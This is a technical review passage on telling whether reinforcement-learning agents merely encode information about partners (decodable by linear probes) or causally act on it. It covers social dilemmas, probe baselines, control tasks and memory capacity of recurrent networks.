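# Decodable versus causally used social variables in reinforcement learning policies

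## Holding information about a partner and acting on it

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning rule makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. When several agents share a game or a simulated world, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so storing information about them can be useful. Researchers look for this information by fitting a simple statistical readout to the trained network's internal activity. They can often decode, for example, how much a partner has contributed so far or which goal the partner is pursuing. But a network can hold information that has no influence on what it does, so showing that the agent takes the partner's record into account when it acts requires separate evidence.

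There is little evidence of this kind for agents that learn together. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability (the study of how trained networks work internally) "anecdotal" in their field and urge colleagues to borrow tools from research on vision and language. Some of the clearest demonstrations that a network can hold information without using it therefore come from networks that count shapes or judge sentences.

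### A policy with memory

At each time step $t$, an agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The *policy* $\pi$ is the trained function that maps what the agent has observed to probabilities over its actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, $R_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, which is the sum of rewards from time $t$ onward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1).

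An agent's current observation rarely contains everything that matters. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Each agent sees only part of the grid, and its network chooses an action from the current frame alone. A shot fired fifty steps ago therefore cannot affect the current choice unless the frame still shows its result.

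A *recurrent* policy lifts this restriction. It carries a vector of activations, the *hidden state* $h_t$, from one step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid h_t)$$

The past can affect the action only through $h_t$, so the hidden state is the natural place to look for a record of the partner. A common choice for $f$ is a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, whose learned gates control what the vector keeps and overwrites. *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016) describes an agent with one LSTM layer between its image-processing layers and its outputs, added to cope with partial observation.

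Many of these agents have two outputs. The *actor* gives the action probabilities, and the *critic* gives a single number, $V(h_t)$, that predicts the return. In the design of Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, actor and critic typically share every layer except the last. Learning moves the policy's parameters in the direction

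$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\bigl(R_t - V(h_t)\bigr)$$

so an action becomes more likely when it brought more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely when it brought less. Meanwhile the critic learns to predict better, and both kinds of update reshape the shared layers.

The training signal consists only of reward and a bonus that keeps the policy random enough to explore. The network receives no label for the share of tokens a partner gave, such as 60%, and no term in the objective requires the hidden state to store that figure or the actor to respond to it. If $h_t$ does encode the figure, this may be because it helped the actor choose actions, because it helped the critic predict reward, or for some other reason.

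### Games in which a partner's record matters

A *social dilemma* is a game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and with the usual payoffs they earn the following (row player first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
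| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff $T = 5$, and the exploited cooperator gets $S = 0$. Mutual cooperation pays each player $R = 3$, and mutual defection pays each $P = 1$. Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma when $R > P$, $R > S$, $2R > T + S$, and players have a motive to defect from greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. In a single round, defection pays 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

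Repeating the game changes the calculation because a partner can now react. *Tit-for-tat* is the strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against it, steady cooperation earns $3/(1-\gamma)$. Steady defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is less whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation does a little better than steady defection, but it also earns less than steady cooperation once $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. Against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, however, steady defection is the best strategy, earning 5 in every round. The best reply therefore depends on the partner, and an agent that meets both kinds can tell them apart only by remembering how they responded.

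Agents can develop this ability by training against varied partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents in a mixed pool of other learners and partners with simple table-based strategies. These agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas agents that trained against a single other learner ended up in mutual defection. The proposed explanation is that diverse opponents give an agent a reason to identify its partner within an episode. But agents also used their sensitivity to a partner to exploit it. An agent that trained against a fixed but adaptive learner learned to extort it and took the larger share of the reward.

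*Reciprocity* means that an agent's treatment of a partner depends on how that partner has treated it. Tit-for-tat is the simplest form. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not single actions, and this is even more true of reciprocity. With a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce identical play, and they differ only after a partner defects.

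Cooperation also comes in degrees, which the public-goods game captures. Each of $n$ players receives $e$ tokens and puts some number $c_i$ of them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor $m$ and splits it equally, so player $i$ ends with

$$e - c_i + \frac{m}{n}\sum_j c_j$$

Take two players, ten tokens each and $m = 1.5$. A token in the pot costs its owner 1 and returns 0.75 to each player. If both give everything, both end with 15. If neither gives, both keep 10. A lone contributor ends with 7.5 and the free rider with 17.5, so the prisoner's dilemma reappears at the extremes with a sliding scale between them. In this game "the partner's past contributions" has a natural meaning as a running average. If $c_t$ now stands for the share of its tokens that the partner gave in round $t$, the average $x_t$ obeys

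$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \frac{c_t - x_{t-1}}{t}$$

A recurrent network could easily keep a running average of a partner's contributions, since each update needs only the old average, the newest contribution and the round number. This average is a *social variable*, a quantity about another agent.

### Reading a variable and setting it

To find out whether $h_t$ contains $x_t$, a researcher freezes the network, records hidden states over many episodes and fits a *linear probe*. For a numerical variable the probe is a linear regression,

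$$\hat{x}_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

and for a variable with categories it is the classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$, the form in which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method. Only $w$ and $b$ (or $W$ and $b$) learn. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without influencing the model. The score that counts comes from episodes kept out of the fitting: accuracy for categories, or for numbers the share of variance explained, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the mean. A variable is *decodable* when the probe predicts it better than suitable baselines allow. The baselines matter, since even the random layers of an untrained network can support a good readout.

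Decodability is thus a statistical relation between activations and a variable over some set of episodes. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov notes that fitting a probe means estimating the mutual information between the two, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. This quantity does not involve the agent's action. Belinkov also observes that researchers train the network on one task and the probe on another, and that the probe's score does not take the original task into account.

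To say that a policy uses information about its partner, and doesn't only hold it, is to make a claim about how its actions would respond if someone intervened on that information. Causal analysis writes $P(Y \mid X = x)$ for the distribution of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ for the distribution that would follow if someone set $X$ to $x$. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that joint data on $X$ and $Y$ directly give $P(Y \mid X = x)$, but that questions about the effect of setting $X$ concern $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$.

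For a policy, $X$ is the network's internal encoding of the social variable and $Y$ is the action. The variable is *causally used* when changing only that encoding changes the actions in the way the variable's meaning predicts. Injecting noise into the hidden state usually alters behaviour somehow, so a change in behaviour alone is weak evidence that the policy uses the partner's record. If a policy reciprocates through its encoding of past contributions, raising the encoded average should make it more generous and lowering it should make it less generous.

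### A network with two units

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-built network that adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. One hidden unit computes $i + j$, another holds $k$, and a third computes the whole sum. The output copies the third unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe recovers $i + j$ perfectly, and $i + j$ looks like a natural intermediate step in the addition, but the network does not use that unit's value to produce its output.

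The same construction works for a policy in the public-goods game. Let the hidden state have two units. Unit $u$ stores the partner's average contribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the update rule above. Unit $v$ stores the current resource level, also from 0 to 1. The actor contributes with probability

$$\pi(\text{contribute} \mid h) = \sigma(0 \cdot u + 8v - 4)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe with weight 1 on $u$ and 0 on $v$ predicts the partner's average without error on any held-out episode. Now intervene. With resources at $v = 0.8$ the policy contributes with probability 0.92. Set $u$ to 0, as if the partner had never given anything, and the probability is 0.92. Set it to 1 and it is still 0.92. Lower $v$ to 0.2 and it drops to 0.08. The probe's score is perfect and the causal effect of the variable is zero.

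An observer who only watches this policy play could easily mistake its behavior for reciprocity. Suppose that half of all games are rich ($v = 0.8$) and half are poor ($v = 0.2$), and that partners also give more in rich games, so that the partner's average $u$ is high in 80% of rich games and 20% of poor ones. The policy will then contribute 75% of the time with generous partners and 25% of the time with stingy ones. If the experimenter instead sets $u$ and leaves the mix of rich and poor games unchanged, the policy contributes 50% of the time whether $u$ is high or low.

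An agent's restraint could plausibly depend on how plentiful resources are. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents fired the beam less when they had trained in environments where apples grew back quickly, though the study compared training environments, not moments within one game.

The correlation also lets a probe predict the partner's generosity when $u$ is deleted and the network keeps no record of the partner. The probe can predict "generous" whenever $v$ is high and be right in 80% of games. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may respond to a feature that merely correlates with its target. Moving the hidden state along this probe's direction would even change the actions, because the direction encodes the resource level. The definition of causal use includes the words "and nothing else" to exclude such cases.

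Trained networks can also contain variables that are decodable but not used, or used where probes decode them poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision network that counts objects in an image. The network processes the image as a grid of patches and produces its answer from a separate summary vector. They fitted probes for the count at each layer, and also replaced activations with ones recorded from an image with a different count. In the final layers, probes on the object patches passed 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches were much less accurate, yet the replacement could flip the answer, so a weak probe score does not rule out use. Probes could read the count from the summary vector by the middle layers, but replacing that vector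 changed the answer only near the end, possibly because later layers were still writing to it. Researchers who claim that a network uses a variable therefore have to specify where in the network it does so and, for a recurrent policy, at which time step.

Whether a model uses decodable information can also be a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that aligned best with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features high on both rankings flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features high on the probe's ranking alone and 1% for 16 random features. Ranking the features on half of the data and testing on the rest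 narrowed the gap between the first two groups to 12% against 8.5%. The features high on the probe's ranking alone therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but a smaller one than the features high on both.

The difference between holding information about a partner and acting on it determines what others can expect from an agent in a social dilemma. Saying that an agent "tracks what others did for it" describes a hidden state, while saying that it "reciprocates" credits it with a disposition that should protect it from free riders and give its partners a reason to keep contributing. The two-unit policy tracks what its partner did but does not reciprocate. If its partner in the ten-token game stops contributing while resources are high, the policy keeps giving as before, and the partner gains an extra 2.5 tokens every round. If the policy instead matched its partner's last contribution,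 the partner would gain the extra 2.5 tokens only once and then earn 10 a round, 5 fewer than the 15 that each player earns when both give everything.

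## What linear probes have read out about other agents

Trained networks are harder to interpret than the two-unit policy because nobody knows in advance which activations carry information about a partner. Researchers have used linear probes to look for a partner's destination, its situation in a game, and its skill. Most of these partners were teammates who shared the agent's reward, so the studies are more about coordination than reciprocity.

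### A partner's destination

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks on a plane. The reward was highest when each landmark had an agent next to it and no agents collided. Each agent observed 14 numbers: its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. For each step, they fitted a linear classifier to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode. They tested the classifiers on a held-out quarter of the episodes.

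On the first hidden layer, these probes were right 50 to 70% of the time, against 33% for guessing. They were less accurate on the second hidden layer and on the raw observations, and close to chance on the agent's actions. An action here is an acceleration, and a push to the left can lead to any of the landmarks, depending on where they lie. A policy could therefore choose its landmark based entirely on its observations of the others and still produce actions that, taken alone, reveal little about where the others were going. The near-chance result on actions is therefore not evidence that the agents ignored one another's destinations.

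The scores come from agents trained with a variant of MADDPG. Under standard MADDPG, each agent settled on a favourite landmark, and a probe could do well by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the agents in every episode so that no agent could count on the others having fixed roles.

They also tested agents with unfamiliar partners by placing one trained agent with two simple agents that each went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one of the three landmarks free. The table shows one training run with the standard method. The first number in each cell is how often the trained agent ended up at that landmark in ordinary play, counting only episodes in which the group covered all three. The second is how often the group covered all three when the simple agents left that landmark free.

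| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| **Agent 2** | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| **Agent 3** | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

Three trained agents together covered all the landmarks in 48% of episodes. The rate fell to 5% when agent 3 had to take landmark 1 and to 2% when it had to take landmark 2. These failures occurred in the standard agents, but the probes decoded partners' goals cleanly in the shuffled agents, which succeeded about as often with fixed-goal partners as with trained ones. The results therefore don't show that the agents encoded their partners' goals and failed to act on them.

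### What a score has to beat

The simplest control is the *majority-class baseline*, the score for always guessing the most common answer. It is about 99% for agent 3's destination, so we would learn almost nothing even from a perfect probe.

Shuffling removes this problem, but 33% is still too low a baseline. If the three agents always ended up at different landmarks and an agent's hidden layer encoded only its own destination, a probe could rule out that landmark for the partner and be right half of the time. Real agents do not always spread out, so knowing an agent's own destination helps somewhat less than this, but it may explain part of the gap between 33% and the reported scores without any modelling of partners. The partner's current position probably explains more of the gap. These agents cannot see one another's velocities and have no memory, so they cannot tell which way another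 agent is moving. A probe that picked the landmark nearest to the partner would presumably become more accurate as the episode went on, as the real probes did.

A *raw-input baseline* applies the same kind of probe to the observations. Matiisen and colleagues made this comparison and concluded from the first hidden layer's better score that the agents had learned to make the destinations more explicit. However, the probe received 128 numbers from the hidden layer and only 14 from the observation. The nearest landmark is also not a linear function of the coordinates, and even a random nonlinear mixture of them could make it easier to decode linearly. Isolating the effect of training requires an *untrained-network baseline*, which applies the same probe to the same architecture with random weights. This baseline can be high in recurrent networks, since even random weights carry traces of earlier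 observations forward. Matiisen and colleagues used random noise as a baseline instead of an untrained network.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, probed an untrained network as well as trained agents. They trained a population of 30 agents to play two-against-two Capture the Flag in a 3D video game from pixels. They wrote 40 yes/no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and applied each at five time offsets, from 20 frames back to 20 frames ahead. For each of the 200 resulting features, they fitted a linear classifier on 4.5 million moments of play and tested it on whole episodes left out of the fitting. Their score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment. Guessing scores 50% however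 rare the "yes" moments are, so a probe can't score well just by always giving the more common answer.

For the feature "both flags are stray", meaning that both had been dropped away from their bases, the probe scored 91% on the best agent and 70% on an agent that had trained only against copies of itself. The researchers also found a single neuron that was active if and only if the teammate was holding the flag. These results are good evidence that the information is present in a simple form, but weaker evidence that training to win games was enough to produce it, because the agents also had extra training objectives, including one for predicting reward.

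Raw-input baselines matter most when the observation already contains the variable being probed. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) compared a linear probe on its players' hidden state with one on their last five observations. "Teammate is closest to the ball" was easier to read from the hidden state, while "teammate has fallen" was easier to read from the observations, possibly because it matters less for what the player does next. Without the comparison, readers might have concluded that the network had learned to track both.

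Another problem is that both football players on a team run copies of the same policy. If the two copies respond to a scene by the same rule, an agent's own inclination to chase the ball also predicts what its teammate will do. A probe can then predict the teammate's behavior from that inclination, even if the network contains nothing specific to the teammate. Using partners with different parameters largely avoids the problem, as in Capture the Flag, where Jaderberg and colleagues drew four different agents from the population for each training game.

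Even with these baselines, it may be unclear how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They built a *control task* by randomly giving each distinct word one of the 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on the real task,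 the second one's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Selectivity can also distinguish a trained network from an untrained one when probe accuracy is similar. Linear probes reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers and 96.6% on the trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

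In a control task for agents, an experimenter would give each partner, rather than each word, a random label and keep it for all of that partner's episodes. A probe that predicts these labels in new episodes is recognising individuals, and it may be doing the same when it seems to read out their skill or generosity. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them elsewhere. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The same objection applies to agents, because a hidden state that distinguishes individual partners would make random labels easier to learn, even though that distinction is itself social information. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to test the probe on new partners, but it does not prove that the network stores nothing about partners.

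### A partner's skill

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied recurrent agents in Overcooked, a game in which two players make and serve soup for a shared reward. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The researchers set each speed by making the partner wait a certain number of time steps between actions. The agent had an extra action that told the partner which of the two jobs to do, so it could gain by finding out which job the partner did faster.

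The researchers recorded hidden states from three kinds of agent, running 20 episodes for each combination of 46 partners and five kitchen layouts. One kind had trained with varied partners and could direct them, one had trained with a single partner, and one had trained with varied partners but could not direct them. At the start of an episode, probes could not predict the partner's speed from any agent's hidden states. Accuracy then rose for all three kinds, most for the one that trained with varied partners and could direct them, and least for the one that could not direct them. The researchers conclude that agents model their partners when they can influence what those partners do.

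However, probes could also read partner speed from the hidden state of the single-partner agent, which had no reason to learn to tell partners apart. They read it better there than from the agent that had met many partners without directing them. Some of the decodable information must therefore come from the way a fast or slow partner changes what happens in the kitchen, which any recurrent network would pick up to some extent. Being able to direct the partner also changes what the agent sees, so the three conditions differ in the agents' experience during the test as well as in what they learned to store.

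An untrained network would help to measure this effect, but the study's baseline was a probe fitted to random vectors. This is a weaker control because random vectors contain no information about the episode, whereas an untrained network receives the same observations as the trained one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which probes a language-model agent, uses random noise and shuffled labels to validate its probing pipeline. A noise baseline can do little more than reveal a mistake in the code or the data split, which must exist if a probe beats chance on noise.

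For each partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues fitted the probe on 16 of the 20 episodes and tested it on the other 4. This keeps nearly identical moments of one episode from appearing in both the training and test sets, but every partner in the test set is also in the training set. The probe could therefore learn to recognise individual partners and memorise their speeds. A stricter test would leave out whole partners, such as those that prepare quickly and serve slowly, while keeping others that prepare equally quickly. If the probe still predicted preparation speed correctly, the hidden state would have to encode speed in a way that carries over between partners. The researchers also trained each agent from five random starting points and kept the one with the highest reward, so the scores describe the most successful agents rather than typical ones.

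A further difficulty is that the researchers predicted the partner's speed at time $t$ from the average of all hidden states up to $t$, whereas the actor has only $h_t$. Suppose the hidden state encodes whether the partner has just moved and loses this information a step later. Its average over a few hundred steps would still give the share of steps on which the partner moved, which is the partner's speed. The probe would then succeed even though no single hidden state encoded the speed. Rising accuracy may therefore reflect the averaging as well as the agent's memory. Fitting the probe to $h_t$ alone would show whether speed can be decoded from the state the actor has.

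The behavioural results are better evidence that the agents adapted to their partners. Agents trained with varied partners made more soup than agents without memory or with only one training partner, and each partner tended to spend more time on the job it did faster. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change, and the new partner spent most of its time on the other job. In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, the averages for the second half moved to the area for episodes that had the new kind of partner throughout.

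The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which observe only their own position, orientation and held object. Here the partners differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. An agent can therefore adjust to a partner it cannot see, but these scores measure performance, not what information about the partner can be decoded from the agent.

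Social information that seems to arise spontaneously can also come from the training objective. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, agents learn a route by following an expert, and a probe finds a neuron that signals whether the expert is present. Probes detected the expert much better in some versions of the agent than in others. The authors attribute this at least partly to an extra loss that trained some versions to attend to other agents. They also intervened on the test data, but measured the effect on the probe's accuracy, not on the agent's behavior.

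### Contributions and cooperation

No published study appears to have probed policies trained by reinforcement learning on a social dilemma for a partner's past contributions, cooperation rate or rewards. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) comes close, but it trains a separate recurrent network on labelled examples to estimate how cooperative an opponent is. This shows that a network can estimate cooperativeness from observed play, not that a policy does so when it learns only from reward. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) cites several other agents whose designers built in a model of the opponent.

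Two studies from 2026 examine agents' internals to answer different questions. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* compares the hidden states of several agents to find out which belong to the same group. Its agents earn reward for choosing the same action as the rest of their group, so they have no incentive to defect. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* uses repeated games, including strategies from the prisoner's dilemma literature. Its networks have 32 recurrent units and see only the opponent's last action and whether it is the first round, so they must store any other information in the hidden state. The hidden state would be a convenient place to probe for an opponent's record, but the study works with the networks' weights instead.

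Such a probe would need a strong raw-input baseline. Suppose half of all partners contribute in 90% of rounds and the other half in 10%. The partner's latest move then identifies its type 90% of the time, so a probe could reach 90% accuracy on a policy with no memory. To detect memory, experimenters need partners whose earlier behavior differs from their latest move. For example, a partner that gave everything for ten rounds and nothing for the next ten has an average contribution of one half, but its latest contribution is zero.

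If partners tend to give less as a game goes on, a probe may also be able to predict their falling averages from a hidden state that contains only the round number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in language models, where a probe's target depends on how far the model has got in its written reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among hidden states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than probes trained on the shuffled labels. In a repeated game, the experimenter would swap the partners' averages between episodes at the same round. A probe that reads only the round number would do equally well with real and swapped averages.

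It would also help to compare the probe's accuracy with an upper bound. Belinkov describes studies that estimate one by training a dedicated model on the original inputs. For a partner's contributions, a detector like the one from 2018 could provide this estimate. If the detector predicted the partner's average contribution almost perfectly from the agent's observations and the probe did much worse, the policy would have discarded much of the partner's record or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

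### Availability, timing and layer

A well-controlled probe can show that information about a partner is available in a simple form and when it appears. As the Capture the Flag agents trained, probes could first read out facts about their own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about the teammate's situation. Using a separate probe for each time step, as in the landmark study, shows when information appears within an episode. The probes in that study beat chance at the first step, before the other agents had done anything, so they must have relied on the starting positions or on conventions from training.

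Matiisen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the second hidden layer reveals less about the other agents' destinations because it is closer to the choice of action. But a probe may score higher on an earlier layer only because that layer contains more raw detail. Hewitt and Liang show that ranking layers by accuracy can mislead, because in ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but clearly less selective.

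Even a well-controlled probe score does not show that the actor responds to the decoded information. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* reports that players had higher ratings when probes could predict more of the game's future from the players' hidden states. Prediction may have helped the players win, but better training could also have improved both their ratings and the probes' accuracy.

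Good behaviour and a good probe score, even together, do not show that the Overcooked agents use an estimate of their partner's speed. An agent could follow a crude rule of giving its partner the other job if the partner has not moved for several steps. The partner would then spend more time on the job it does faster, and the agent would adjust when a new partner arrived. The rule needs some memory, which would explain why agents without it did worse. But it does not need an estimate of the partner's speed, and the actor could ignore any such estimate that a probe found in the hidden state. Ruling this out would require changing the encoded speed while leaving the kitchen as it is, which Mon-Williams and colleagues did not do. As future work, they propose starting an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode and testing whether it adapts faster to the same partner than an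 agent with a blank memory. This would test whether the memory as a whole is useful, but it would carry over everything else in the hidden state along with the partner's speed.

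## Why a network keeps social information its actions ignore

Training can leave an estimate of a partner's speed or generosity in an agent's hidden state even if the agent never acts on it, because the training objective doesn't penalize extra information there. Such information can get there in several ways, and some of it is present before training starts.

### Traces of earlier input

Take a single recurrent unit whose only input is the partner's contribution $c_t$. In each round it keeps a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its old value and adds some of the new contribution:

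$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,c_t$$

Substituting this equation into itself over and over gives

$$h_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k c_{t-k}$$

Even without learning, the unit therefore holds a weighted average of the partner's contributions, with older ones counting for less. If contributions vary independently from round to round, a probe on this one unit explains 81% of the variance in the partner's average over the last ten rounds when $\lambda = 0.9$. When $\lambda = 0.5$, older contributions fade faster and the probe explains only 30%. Stable habits are easier to decode. If half of the partners cooperate in 90% of rounds and half in 10%, the unit with $\lambda = 0.9$ ends up near 0.9 or 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and a threshold at 0.5 almost never misclassifies a partner.

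A network of many units can retain more detail. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, write the state of a linear network with $N$ units as

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + C c_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} A^j C\, c_{t-j}$$

where $A$ contains the recurrent weights and $C$ the input weights, and $A$ is small enough for old inputs to fade. A probe $w$ then computes $\sum_j (w^\top A^j C)\,c_{t-j}$, which is another weighted sum of past contributions. The probe has $N$ adjustable weights, so fitting it can bring this sum close to the last contribution, the average of the last ten, or many other summaries of the partner's record.

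*Echo state networks* are built on this property. Their designers leave the recurrent weights at random values and train only a linear readout, which amounts to fitting a probe to an untrained network. The standard measure of what such a network retains is its *memory capacity*. For each delay $\tau$, it takes the share of variance in the input from $\tau$ steps ago that the best linear readout can explain, and it adds up these shares. With inputs measured from their mean,

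$$MC = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \left(1 - \frac{\min_w E\big[(c_{t-\tau} - w^\top h_t)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(c_t)}\right), \qquad 1 \le MC \le N$$

The bounds hold for inputs that are independent over time. For the single leaky unit, the share at delay $\tau$ is $(1-\lambda^2)\lambda^{2\tau}$, and these shares add up to exactly 1 for any $\lambda$. A slower leak extends the memory into the past but makes it less accurate for recent rounds. A random linear network with $N$ units almost surely reaches the upper bound, so a layer of 128 units has a capacity of 128 without any training.

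Real networks fall short of this. In *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, Jaeger (2002) fed random numbers to a random network of 20 nonlinear units and fitted linear readouts to recover earlier inputs. The error was less than 1% of the input's variance at a delay of 8 steps and about half the variance at 16 steps. At 20 steps, recall failed completely. Making the input weights a hundred times smaller kept the units in their nearly linear range and reduced the error at 20 steps to about 8% of the variance. A linear network of 400 units had a measured capacity of about 120, a shortfall that Jaeger attributes to rounding errors. Adding noise reduced the capacity further.

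In *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) prove that when inputs are randomly $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, much like a partner's choices to cooperate or defect, changing $\sigma$ alone can move a network's memory capacity from $N$ to 1. Small inputs keep the network nearly linear, while large ones drive every unit to an extreme value, so that the state reflects only the latest input. How much of a partner's record an untrained policy retains therefore depends on details such as whether the environment codes defection as $-1$ or $-10$. Researchers have to measure this baseline with the architecture and input scaling of the policy they study.

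The form of the input matters too. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) plotted the hidden activations of policies for a robot arm that picks up objects. Even a policy with random weights placed situations with similar rewards close together when its input was a compact code from a separately trained image model, but not when it received the raw images. Likewise, a partner's last move should be easier to decode from an untrained network if the environment reports the move as a number than if it shows the partner on screen.

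Training a network on reward may add little to what a probe can decode from it. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a policy that builds molecules step by step and learns from a reward for the finished molecule. Linear probes predicted chemical properties from its activations, but they did nearly as well on an untrained copy of the network. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without, and the gap was at most 0.036 for any property. Only the trained policy could build high-reward molecules, so these probes did not detect whatever it had learned. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) reports a similar result for a network trained to predict how a video game would continue. Some features of the game became easier to decode than from an untrained network only after the researchers added a second training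 loss, which rewarded the network for making other features linearly decodable.

### What the critic has to predict

Training can also create a record of the partner that the actor does not need. Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and its partners cooperate with a fixed probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, whatever the agent does. Defecting against a partner that cooperates with probability 0.9 earns $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 4.6$ per round, for a return of $4.6/(1-0.9) = 46$. Defecting against the other type earns 1.4 per round, for a return of 14. The table compares these returns with those from always cooperating, and adds two other kinds of partner.

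| Agent's policy | Partner cooperates 90% of the time | Partner cooperates 10% of the time | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 27 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 46 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

Defection is always best with the first two types of partner, so the actor can ignore which type it is playing with, but the critic has to predict a return of 46 for one and 14 for the other. If both types are equally common and the critic ignores the difference, its best prediction is 30, which is always off by 16. When the actor and critic share every layer but the last, reducing this error requires encoding the partner's type in the shared hidden state.

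This also explains why a linear probe would find the type. The correct value is $14 + 32p$, where $p$ is the probability that the partner is the generous type, given its record so far. The critic's last layer is usually linear, so if the critic predicts this value accurately, its output weights are a linear readout of $p$. After three rounds, guessing the type from the majority of the partner's moves is right 97% of the time.

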